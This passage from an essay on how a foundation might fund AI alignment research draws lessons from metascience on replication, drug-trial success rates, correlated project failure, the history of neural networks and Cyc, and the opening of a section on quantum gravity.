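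### Independent teams and replication

A field can also go wrong by believing results that aren't true. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) tested 51,292 published claims that a certain drug increases or decreases the activity of a certain gene. It compared them with data from a separate programme in which robots had exposed human cells to thousands of compounds and recorded how gene activity changed. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' data showed a change in the same direction.

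The published claims matched 56 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. They matched more often where the robots measured a consistent effect across conditions. In that group, claims that mostly rested on a single paper replicated 19 percent more often than chance, and claims with about seven supporting papers replicated 45.5 percent more often than chance (with an interval of 22 to 74 percent).

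The researchers then looked at who had written the papers behind 2,493 claims that each had support from several papers. In a centralised community, a few people write most of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. So if a claim from the least centralised community had a 75 percent chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have about 52 percent. A claim with many supporting papers did little better than a single-paper claim if those papers all came from a centralised community.

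Pairs of papers that shared an author also agreed suspiciously often, reporting findings in the same direction 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for pairs by separate teams.

It is less certain that centralisation causes the failures. Many laboratories will confirm an effect that is easy to reproduce, while only the discoverers will report one that others can't find, so weak claims might produce the centralised pattern of authors rather than result from it. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experiments, which helps, but they didn't assign claims to communities at random. They also note that repeated collaborations are more productive than new ones, so a funder who breaks up established teams trades output for reliability.

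For alignment, the finding supports having independent teams check the *same* claim by different methods. People could easily misapply it to justify funding forty unrelated agendas. If each of those groups makes its own claims and nobody checks anyone else's, the field ends up with forty results that each rest on one paper. Funding replication would fit this evidence better.

Alignment also has no counterpart to the robots' data. Cheap AI agents could supply something similar for failures researchers can already measure, by rerunning published methods on many models. Unlike the robots, however, AI agents have read the literature, which is a disadvantage.

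### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin looked for an event that would remove a field's leader without changing much else. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), they followed the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active and compared them with similar fields whose leaders lived.

After a field's leader died, the leader's collaborators published much less in the field. Other scientists published about 8 percent more, and their extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of these authors were new to the field and drew on different earlier work. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader while he or she was alive.

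This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because the timing of a premature death has little to do with the state of a field. Consistent with this, Danchev and colleagues found that when the first confirmation of a well-supported drug claim came from people who had reported the claim themselves, the community around it ended up much more centralised. They suggest that outsiders may have stayed away.

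But the gain depends on outsiders who are ready to move in and have their own laboratories and salaries. Life science has many of them. In alignment, machine learning academics could fill that role for interpretability or jailbreaks. The theory of agency is so small that a leader's collaborators might be most of the field, and losing the leader could reduce the amount of work done. For a funder, an increase of 8 percent is at most a reason to reserve some grants for people with no ties to established groups, not a reason to weaken a productive group on purpose.

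### Large fields as a wider check

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied fields beyond biomedicine. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects, to see what changes when researchers publish more papers a year in a subject.

A paper counted as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the work it built on. As fields grew, the share of disruptive papers fell and the list of leading papers changed less.

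| Papers published in a year | Share of papers that are disruptive |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 percent |
| 10,000 | 27 percent |
| 100,000 | 13 percent |

The year-to-year correlation in the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers rose from 0.25 in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields publishing 100,000. Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers rely on work they already know, and that new ideas arriving too fast crowd one another out. If they are right, a funder who adds researchers and papers to a field can slow its rate of change.

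Silva's count of 1,282 conference papers on safety in 2025 would put alignment near the small end of the scale, where the effect has barely begun. If the count keeps growing as it did between 2024 and 2025, it will pass 10,000 in 2028. But alignment researchers also read and publish within artificial intelligence, which was already one of the ten largest subjects in the data, so Silva's count may understate the crowding.

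A field's size may not be what slows its progress. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans describe a rival account, in which small new fields explore until they find a fruitful set of ideas and then grow because of it. They found effects of size beyond those of time, but they can't rule this account out. The phage group fits it rather well, since the field grew after its members had agreed on what to study.

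Citations are also an odd measure of progress. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, from 1976, describes a way to measure protein. It has ranked first every year since 1982, yet as the two researchers concede, hardly anyone would say that the field stood still. The same papers may stay at the top only because everyone uses the same good tool.

### The comparison already inside the advice

Three of these four studies use only biomedical data. In the fourth, five of the ten largest subjects are biomedical, including biochemistry and oncology. So a funder who cites metascience in support of bold outsiders is usually comparing alignment with biomedicine, perhaps without noticing.

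The four studies also have authors in common, with James Evans on three and Rzhetsky on two. By the standard that Danchev and colleagues apply to drug research, the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected papers would be. The overlap doesn't suggest that the findings are wrong, but it is a reason to want the same result from other teams studying other sciences.

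Much of the later work uses the same data. *Hidden in plain sight* cites an estimate that 70 percent of research on human proteins still concerns the 10 percent known before the human genome was sequenced. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists more readily combine facts that are already close together in the citation network. Stoeger and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that promising genes go unstudied even when the tools exist. They suspect that the pattern extends to other sciences, citing mathematicians, who for centuries dealt almost only with smooth curves. The example is good, but it is much weaker evidence than their data on genes.

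Biomedicine differs from alignment in ways that affect the advice. Its researchers can run many experiments whose failures do little harm, at least before a drug reaches patients. They leave a long record of published claims, while companies keep some of the most relevant alignment work private. None of the four studies needed to account for whether a result arrived by a certain date.

The missing date could reverse a recommendation. Suppose that a cautious strategy makes ten useful discoveries a year, and a bold one makes two a year for the first ten years and thirty a year after that. The bold strategy overtakes the cautious one after 14 years, and after 25 years it has made 470 discoveries, compared with 250. A biologist should choose the bold strategy. A funder who thinks alignment has ten years should choose the cautious one, because it would make 100 discoveries in that time and the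 bold one would make 20.

Those numbers are invented, and a bold strategy might produce useful results sooner. Metascientists could find out by measuring how long unfashionable work takes to produce something useful in fields as small and young as alignment. They haven't done much of this yet. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2022) concludes that the best ways to grow a new field remain unclear.

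## Drug development and its failure rates

Drug development keeps much better records of failure than most fields. Since 2007, US law has required companies to register their clinical trials, so researchers can count the drugs that failed as well as those that reached pharmacies. This greatly reduces survivorship bias and lets funders estimate the benefit of backing more projects.

### From target to approval

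A drug project usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, and then test it in cells and animals. Most ideas end there. The rest go on to trials in people, which have three phases:

- **Phase I** tests safety, usually in a few dozen people.
- **Phase II** tests whether the drug works against a particular disease.
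- **Phase III** tests it in many more patients, often against existing treatments.

The company then applies to a regulator for approval. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, put the average time from first idea to launch at 14 years and research spending at 6.1 billion dollars per new drug.

### How often drugs succeed

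The usual baseline comes from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), which traced more than 21,000 compounds through trials between 2000 and 2015. It treated each pairing of a drug with a disease as one programme and found that 13.8 percent of programmes entering Phase I ended in approval. A newer count of 10,954 programmes, in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), gives 6.7 percent. This is a white paper from Citeline, which sells data on trials.

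| Step | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Earlier industry count, 2011–2020 | Chancellor, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I to II | 66.4% | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| Phase II to III | 58.3% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Phase III to application | – | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| Application to approval | – | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Phase III to approval | 59.0% | 52.4% | 50.5% |
| **Phase I to approval** | **13.8%** | **7.9%** | **6.7%** |

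Much of the difference is due to method. When a drug appeared in Phase III with no recorded Phase II trial, Wong and colleagues assumed that it had passed Phase II. The older method counts only recorded steps, and on the same data it gave 6.9 percent. (Their 13.8 percent is lower than the three phase rates multiplied together, because the overall figure leaves out programmes still running in later phases.)

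Success rates have fallen even when measured the same way. Chancellor's series stood at 10.4 percent in 2014. He thinks one reason is that companies now look for signs of benefit as early as Phase I and drop weak drugs sooner, which saves money. Better early screening alone should have raised Phase III success rates, but those fell too.

Schuhmacher and colleagues found a higher average, 14.3 percent, across 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, with a range from 8 to 23 percent. They counted each active ingredient once and called it a success if it won a first approval, even if it had failed against four diseases before winning approval for a fifth. The most recent update, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), reports that success rates across the industry were unchanged from the year before.

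The disease matters more than any of these choices.

| Disease area | Wong and colleagues | Chancellor |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Brain and nervous system | 15.0% | 5.3% (neurology), 8.8% (psychiatry) |
| Autoimmune disease | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Infectious disease | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| Heart and circulation | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Eye disease | 32.6% | 11.2% |
| Vaccines | 33.4% | – |

The first column shows that a vaccine entering Phase I is about ten times as likely to be approved as a cancer drug. Chancellor attributes such differences partly to how well researchers understand the disease and whether they have a reliable way to measure improvement. Alignment would probably rank near the bottom of the table on both counts.

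All these rates also start at Phase I, after laboratory work has eliminated most of the bad ideas. Wong and colleagues mention that people often quote a success rate of 1 to 3 percent when they include the earlier stages. An alignment agenda that nobody has tried on a very capable system is more like an untested drug target than a drug in Phase I, so "about one in ten" would be a generous guess for its chance of success.

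### The chance that at least one project works

A field can have a good chance of success even when each project's chance is low. If *n* independent projects each succeed with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with the forty groups earlier.

Now suppose that all the projects share an assumption, and that it is false with probability *c*. If it is false, every project fails. If it is true, each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of at least one success becomes

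(1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets can never exceed 1, so the whole can never exceed 1 − *c*, however many projects there are. With *p* at 5 percent:

| Projects | Independent | Shared assumption, 20% likely to be false | Shared assumption, 50% likely to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| 40 | 87% | 70% | 44% |
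| 150 | 99.95% | 80% | 50% |

The independent column seems to strongly favor the foundation funding forty small groups rather than four large teams. If each small group has a 5 percent chance of success, each large team would need a 40 percent chance for the four teams to have the same chance of at least one success.

The last column shows why the foundation should look for projects that rest on different assumptions, not just for more projects. Going from 40 projects to 150 raises the chance of at least one success by only six points, from 44 to 50 percent. Keeping 40 projects but resting half of them on a second assumption, also 50 percent likely to be false and unrelated to the first, raises it from 44 to 54 percent. With 150 projects, the same change raises it from 50 to 74 percent. With only four projects at 5 percent each, the change adds almost nothing, because the projects will probably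 fail for their own reasons.

*Commercializing biomedical research through securitization techniques* (Fernandez, Stein and Lo, 2012) used the independent version to design a fund. Its example is a drug project that costs 200 million dollars over ten years and has a 5 percent chance of success. A success would be worth 12.3 billion dollars at the end. The average return is good, at 11.9 percent a year, but an investor in a single project would have a 95 percent chance of losing everything.

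A fund with 30 billion dollars could back 150 such projects. It would have a 99.95 percent chance of at least one success and a 99.6 percent chance of at least two, the number it needs to repay 24.6 billion dollars of bonds. The risk of default, 0.4 percent, is similar to the historical rate for the safest class of corporate bonds. But an added 10 percent chance that all 150 projects would fail together would raise the risk of default to about 10.4 percent.

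Fernandez and colleagues say that real projects are almost never independent. Their simulation of a cancer drug fund assumed a correlation of 20 percent between any two projects, and they noted that cancers share biochemical pathways. They also acknowledge that their plan borrows from the kind of finance that played a role in the financial crisis. They list the widespread belief that house prices would keep rising as one cause of the housing boom and bust. Mortgages in different towns can look independent even when they depend on that same belief.

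The fund has another advantage that doesn't depend on the formula. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a small company with one or two drugs tends to keep developing them until the money runs out, because everyone's job depends on them. A fund with 150 projects can stop the weak ones and move the money. Forty small alignment groups would be in the same position as the small companies, and few would recommend closing their own agenda. A larger organisation running many agendas might drop the failing ones more readily, provided that it could identify them.

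### Amyloid, or many drugs with one assumption

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the build-up of amyloid starts the disease. They had good evidence, including inherited mutations that affect amyloid and cause Alzheimer's in middle age. Over the following decades, companies spent billions of dollars on drugs to stop the body making amyloid or to clear it away.

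| Drug | How it acts on amyloid | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Semagacestat | Blocks one enzyme that helps make it | The company halted trials in 2010 after patients did worse than on placebo |
| Verubecestat | Blocks a different enzyme | The company stopped two large trials, in 2017 and 2018, without finding a benefit |
| Solanezumab | Antibody that binds loose amyloid | Missed its main goals in trials reported in 2012 and 2016 |
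| Aducanumab | Antibody that clears plaques | The company stopped its trials in 2019, won a disputed US approval in 2021 and gave the drug up in 2024 |
| Lecanemab | Antibody that clears plaques | Slowed decline in a trial reported in 2022 |

All the drugs depended on the assumption that lowering amyloid in people who already had symptoms would slow their decline, though they lowered it in different ways. Some targeted one of two enzymes, and others were antibodies that bind different forms of amyloid. Some companies were very confident in the assumption. Wong and colleagues cite aducanumab as a drug that skipped Phase II. Early results had shown that it cleared plaques, and the hope was that this would also help patients.

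Lecanemab then had modest success. Over 18 months, patients with early Alzheimer's who took it worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points on placebo, which is about 27 percent slower. Donanemab, which US regulators approved in 2024, had a broadly similar effect. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and doctors disagree about whether patients and their families would notice the benefit.

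So the assumption was not entirely false, but it was less useful than people had hoped. Some of the earlier drugs had removed little plaque, and several trials had enrolled people whose disease was further advanced. The failures may have shared these narrower faults rather than a false assumption. The formula treats a shared assumption as either true or false, but it may be partly right, and researchers may need many failures to find out which part is right.

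This makes it hard to say what a funder should have done. A funder who gave up on amyloid after 2016 would have missed the first drugs to slow the disease, but one who funded only amyloid would have had just a small benefit to show after thirty years. The journalist Sharon Begley reported in 2019 that scientists with other theories of Alzheimer's had struggled for decades to win grants and publish. Nobody knows whether those theories would have led to better drugs, partly because research on them received so little money.

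The foundation could at least ask every applicant which belief, if false, would make their project fail, and count how many other applicants share it. For example, thirty of forty alignment groups might depend on the assumption that a model's stated reasoning reflects what it is actually doing. If that assumption is false, all thirty projects would fail together, and only the other ten would carry separate risks.

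### Better tests or more candidates

Over the decades in which amyloid drugs were failing, chemists became able to make and screen far more compounds, which should have made drugs cheaper to discover. But Scannell and Bosley (2016) note in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that research costs for each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation, and that drugs in trials now fail more often than in the 1970s.

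Their explanation centres on predictive validity, which is how closely a drug's results in laboratory or animal tests correlate with its results in patients. In their model, raising that correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a company scores *N* candidates with a laboratory test and develops the one with the highest score. If scores and true merit both follow a bell curve and have correlation *r*, the expected merit of the chosen drug is *r* × *m*, where *m* is the expected top score among *N* candidates and both merit and scores are measured in standard deviations above average. But *m* grows very slowly with *N*. It is about 2.5 for 100 candidates, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

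| Correlation between test and patients | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 |

Improving the test from 0.4 to 0.5 is nearly as good as screening ten times as many candidates, and improving it to 0.6 is nearly as good as screening a hundred times as many. These gains can be worth a lot of money, because *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75 percent of development costs to drugs that fail.

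Some commonly used tests are poor predictors of whether a drug will work in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed 83 drug treatments that had gone from studies of injured rodents to human trials. Only three clearly succeeded, meaning they were new drugs approved for the use that researchers had tested, and four more succeeded with caveats. Another 29 had approval for other uses, which means many of the treatments were good drugs, but the rodent studies were a bad guide to whether they would help with the injury being tested.

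Some evidence also suggests that better tests help. Wong and colleagues found that programmes had a 10.3 percent chance of approval when companies used a biological marker to choose patients likely to respond, compared with 5.5 percent when they didn't. But companies may use markers mainly where they already understand the disease. The advantage also disappeared when the comparison included trials that were still evaluating new markers.

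Recent trial results for drugs developed using AI also fit the argument, though the samples are small. Roland reports that drugs from small companies using AI passed Phase I 75 percent of the time, well above the rate for similar companies, but did no better in Phase II. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes a similar pattern and a dispute about its cause. One suggestion is that most of these drugs act on familiar targets, where safety problems are less likely. A well-designed molecule may be safer, but it won't help patients if its target has little to do with the disease.

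Cheap AI agents let alignment researchers try many more training methods, but they don't automatically make today's benchmark scores better predictors of how a much more capable system will behave later. If Scannell and Bosley's argument carries over to alignment research, the foundation might gain more from a modestly better test than from ten times as many methods.

They also suggest why good tests may be scarce. A test that predicts well tends to lead to good treatments, after which researchers and companies lose interest in both the disease and the test, leaving the diseases with bad tests. Something similar could happen in alignment, as developers fix the failures they can measure and are gradually left with the ones they can't.

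### No Phase III, and no agreed way to count

Drug companies can eventually find out how good their tests were. In a Phase III trial, researchers assign patients to groups at random and measure an outcome chosen in advance, and a regulator can then rule on the results. The rulings aren't perfect. US regulators approved aducanumab although nearly all of their outside advisers thought the evidence too weak. A failed programme doesn't always mean a bad drug either, since Chancellor names poor sales prospects as a leading reason for stopping. Still, researchers can use thousands of these verdicts to estimate *p* and to check which laboratory results predicted success.

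Alignment has no such verdict for the systems that matter most. Researchers can check whether results on small models hold for larger existing ones, which gives them some idea of *r*, but only up to today's models. Any value of *p* for solving the whole problem is a guess. Many forecasts also put advanced AI less than 14 years away, which is how long a drug takes to develop. If they are right, alignment researchers will have to run more of their attempts in parallel.

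Even the number of attempts, *n*, is uncertain for alignment research. A drug programme is one drug for one disease, and the company registers its trials, but alignment agendas have no such boundaries. Arb Research's review counts interpretability as fourteen agendas. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent. If the same work counts as one agenda, the chance is 5 percent.

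Alignment groups could record in a register, at the start of each project, what they are trying to show, which assumptions they depend on and what result would make them stop. Funders could then count failures and see which projects failed together. After a few years they would know how often agendas reach their own goals, though they still couldn't calculate the odds of solving alignment.

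## Neural networks before 2012

Drug companies rarely learn whether a project they stopped would have worked later, but AI researchers learned this about neural networks. Most gave up on the approach around 1970, a few carried on, and it now underlies nearly every leading AI system. People who want funders to protect unfashionable work often cite this history.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by their weights, adds up the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. A training procedure runs through examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so nobody writes rules for the task.

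In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a network called the perceptron to recognise simple images. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a version with 400 input units, 512 units in the middle and eight output units. Training adjusted only the weights on the last set of connections. It was certain to find weights that sorted the examples correctly if any existed.

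For some tasks no such setting exists. Suppose an output unit should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

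One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends the output a negative signal strong enough to cancel the inputs' signals.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT favoured a rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as symbols and rules. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, they proved limits on how a perceptron can detect properties of a whole image. To tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even, it needs at least one middle unit that receives signals from every point. To tell whether a shape is in one piece, it needs units that take in more points as the image grows, and many hundreds of points for an image of 100 by 100. These limits mattered because the perceptron was supposed to work by combining small, local pieces of information.

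Minsky and Papert's proofs covered networks with one trainable layer. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could do more, but they didn't know how to train them. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with more layers. They gave an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers was "sterile", and said that checking this judgement was an important problem.

According to *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996), many readers took the book to show that neural networks could make no further progress. Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own money and authority. He belongs to a school of sociology that refuses to explain the outcome of a scientific dispute by the technical merits of the winning side, so he would have looked for a social cause in any case.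 But the readers' conclusion did go well beyond the theorems. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, complained in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure.

### The decline began before the book

By the mid-1960s the field was already in trouble. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network in 1966 and moved to robotics. Bernard Widrow, another pioneer, applied his training method to antennas and telephone systems, where it worked well. Rosenblatt continued on a small scale until he died in 1971.

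The US Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main backer, gave grants of around 40,000 or 50,000 dollars. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Papert later acknowledged that he and Minsky had written *Perceptrons* partly because they thought money and effort were being wasted on neural networks. Papert (1988) also complained that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale.

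A single funder's preference therefore strongly influenced which approach got large machines. It is less clear whether neural networks would have advanced with ARPA's money. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the naval office, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

### How the work survived

Olazaran lists twelve researchers who worked on neural networks or related topics in the 1970s, and says the list is incomplete. A larger share of the work was done in Europe than before. Much of it moved into neuroscience and psychology, where people studied how brains form maps or store memories, and where it mattered less that AI researchers thought the approach was finished. The work survived largely because researchers in other fields had their own reasons to do it, and no funder had to plan to preserve it.

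Interest in neural networks returned in the 1980s, partly because backpropagation let researchers train several layers at once. This method starts from the error at the output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed. Chips had also become cheaper, and symbolic AI performed poorly at speech and pattern recognition.

Enthusiasm faded again in the 1990s, although banks were using neural networks to read cheques by then. Networks with many layers were still hard to train, and other methods often worked as well on the small datasets of the day and were less trouble to use.

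Geoffrey Hinton, one of the twelve on Olazaran's list, moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and a Canadian government research council. In 2004 he and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which he led for ten years. CIFAR's own account, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), lists eleven early members, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. A week-long summer school with 28 students followed in 2005.

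*How artificial intelligence revolution* (2016) puts the programme's budget at about 10 million dollars over ten years. The figure is rough, because the source is a blog post that reads like a copied newspaper article. Shared equally among eleven people, the money would have been about 90,000 dollars a year each, too little to run a laboratory. The programme probably did more by bringing scattered people together than by paying for their research.

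Hinton has given CIFAR different amounts of credit for his move to Canada. He told CIFAR that he came "partly" because of its fellowship, but Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) quotes him as saying that he would never have moved without CIFAR. The second remark appeared in a report that CIFAR was losing 16 million dollars of promised government money, when its supporters had reason to stress its importance.

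### What changed by 2012

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best team.

They trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, far more than earlier researchers had. They used two graphics processors, chips developed for video games that also suited the arithmetic of neural networks. They also used some newer methods, such as switching off random units during training so that the network relied less on any one of them. But the basic design was old. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, note that many of the key concepts date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers couldn't use them at scale until suitable hardware, software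 and data became available.

### Patronage or cheap chips

The argument for patronage is that about a million dollars a year helped keep together people who knew how to use the chips when they arrived. A funder who waits for proof that an approach works may find that nobody is left who understands it. Individual researchers have little reason to prevent this. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even when society would benefit from continued work on an alternative.

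Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, explains success differently. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. By this explanation, people who bought graphics hardware to play games may have helped neural networks more than any funder did. A reader commenting on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that making neural networks work twenty years earlier would probably have taken an unaffordable amount of silicon.

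The lottery also supports part of the case for patronage. If an idea can fail for lack of suitable hardware, its failure is weak evidence that the idea is bad, and a funder should be slower to write it off. But continuing to fund the idea won't make the hardware available sooner. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers develop algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

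Nobody knows how long the breakthrough would have taken without CIFAR. The main ideas had been published and the chips were coming anyway, so somebody else would probably have combined them, perhaps a few years later. Saying that CIFAR brought the breakthrough forward by a few years is a much weaker claim than saying it saved neural networks, though those years might have been worth many times ten million dollars.

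Some alignment agendas may need more capable models before they can progress, as neural networks needed faster chips. Having one model check another's arguments, for example, was hardly worth testing when models couldn't follow an argument. The foundation with 20 million dollars could ask the people behind each neglected agenda what it still needs and when they expect to have it.

### Cyc, which also had decades

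In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having people enter facts and rules by hand. He expected that once the system had enough of them, it would learn the rest by reading. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, after 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work, without the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting.

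Cyc did have some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it detected a possible case of insider dealing, using an organisational chart which showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, considers Cyc neither a success nor a failure, and points out that very few AI companies have lasted forty years.

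Cyc had about twenty times the reported budget of CIFAR's programme, and its funders were at least as patient. So patient funding alone isn't enough for a research programme to succeed. Cyc is an imperfect control, though, because symbolic AI was still the leading approach in 1984. A cautious funder that year might well have chosen Cyc over neural networks.

Cyc is also still well known enough that someone wrote an obituary for it. Because of survivorship bias, we hear even less about neglected ideas that never received funding like Cyc's 200 million dollars. Klinger and colleagues begin their paper with a 2017 interview in which the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, inspired by backpropagation, hopes his own work will pay off in the same way, perhaps after "another couple decades". He may be right, but anyone with a neglected idea can make the same comparison.

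Suppose that one neglected approach in fifty eventually revives, and that keeping each one alive costs 10 million dollars. A foundation that can't tell which will revive would have to spend an average of 500 million dollars per revival. That would still have been a bargain for neural networks, but the foundation couldn't afford it.

### Whether AI research has narrowed again

Neural networks now dominate AI, and some researchers worry that the field has again committed to one approach too early. Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of this in preprints posted up to August 2020. They sorted the AI papers by topic, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how much the topics differed. On most measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017.

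They also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. But some of the narrowest organisations were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, though those estimates are very uncertain.

So by 2020 AI research had stopped broadening, which is a weaker finding than narrowing. Counting topics may also miss the main worry, which is the loss of rival methods. If everyone applied the same kind of neural network to medicine, driving and translation, measured diversity could rise while other methods disappeared. Klinger and colleagues did find that topics linked to symbolic AI had become less prominent.

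Newer measurements cover particular parts of AI research. In Silva's count, most safety papers fell into three kinds of work. AI agents' ideas ranged less widely than those in human papers, so heavier use of agents could narrow research further.

Hardware could have a similar effect. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips specialised for transformers, the design behind most language models, could hold back alternatives that might be better in the long run. The argument is based on incentives, and the paper does not measure how much has been lost. If it is right, alignment methods that depend on the details of transformers are less likely to become obsolete soon, because developers are less likely to switch to another design.

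### If alignment has years

How long neural networks took to pay off depends on when we start counting.

| Starting point | Years until the 2012 contest |
|---|---|
| Rosenblatt announces the perceptron, 1958 | 54 |
| Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons*, 1969 | 43 |
| Backpropagation becomes widely known, 1986 | 26 |
| CIFAR's programme begins, 2004 | 8 |

Eight years is encouraging, but CIFAR funded people who already had working methods and decades of experience, while a new alignment agenda is closer to the stage the perceptron was at in 1958.

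Suppose a neglected agenda is sound and has a 4 percent chance each year of getting whatever it lacks, for an average wait of 25 years. It then has an 18 percent chance of getting it within five years and a 34 percent chance within ten. If only one neglected agenda in ten is sound, a given one has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding within five years and a 3 percent chance within ten.

Alignment agendas that need more capable models should have a shorter wait than neural networks did, because companies release new models every few months. Researchers could keep the code and test results from abandoned methods and retest those methods on each new generation of models. Cheap AI agents could do much of the retesting when the results can be scored. This would cost far less than paying a team to continue with a method that doesn't work yet.

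Theory is harder to preserve this way because a theorist may be waiting for an idea, which could take decades, as in parts of theoretical physics. Agent foundations is so small that there may be no more people who could carry it on than there are on Olazaran's list for the 1970s. Matching CIFAR's million dollars a year for three years would take $3 million of the foundation's $20 million. That would be a reasonable price for keeping those people in the field, provided the foundation doesn't count on a result by the deadline.

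## Theoretical physics without decisive experiments

Physicists who work on quantum gravity have never had a result that nearly all of them accepted, as AI researchers did with the 2012 photograph contest. They want a single theory to cover both general relativity, Einstein's account of gravity, and quantum mechanics, which describes matter at very small scales. Each theory works extremely well where physicists normally use it, but the two conflict in extreme conditions such as the centre of a black hole.

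String theory is the best-known example. Its critics say it grew so large more because of prestige and hiring than because of evidence. Their dispute with string theorists is a useful comparison for alignment research because it shows how a field can divide its effort when experiments can't settle its arguments.

### Why quantum gravity is hard to test

Theorists expect the effects of quantum gravity to become obvious at around the Planck length, 10⁻³³ centimetres. As the string theorist Joe Polchinski explains in *Guest Blogger*, a 2006 review of two books by critics, an atom magnified a billion times would be the size of a coffee cup. The Planck length would have to be magnified a trillion trillion times to reach the size of an unmagnified atom.

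Physicists study shorter distances by colliding particles at higher energies. They would need about a thousand trillion times the energy of the most powerful collider, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Polchinski mentions at least half a dozen ways indirect evidence might appear at energies within reach, but calls each a long shot.

String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. In *String and M-theory*, Michael Duff (2011) writes that each way of vibrating corresponds to a different particle, including one that carries gravity. The theory requires nine dimensions of space, so six of them must be curled up too small to see.

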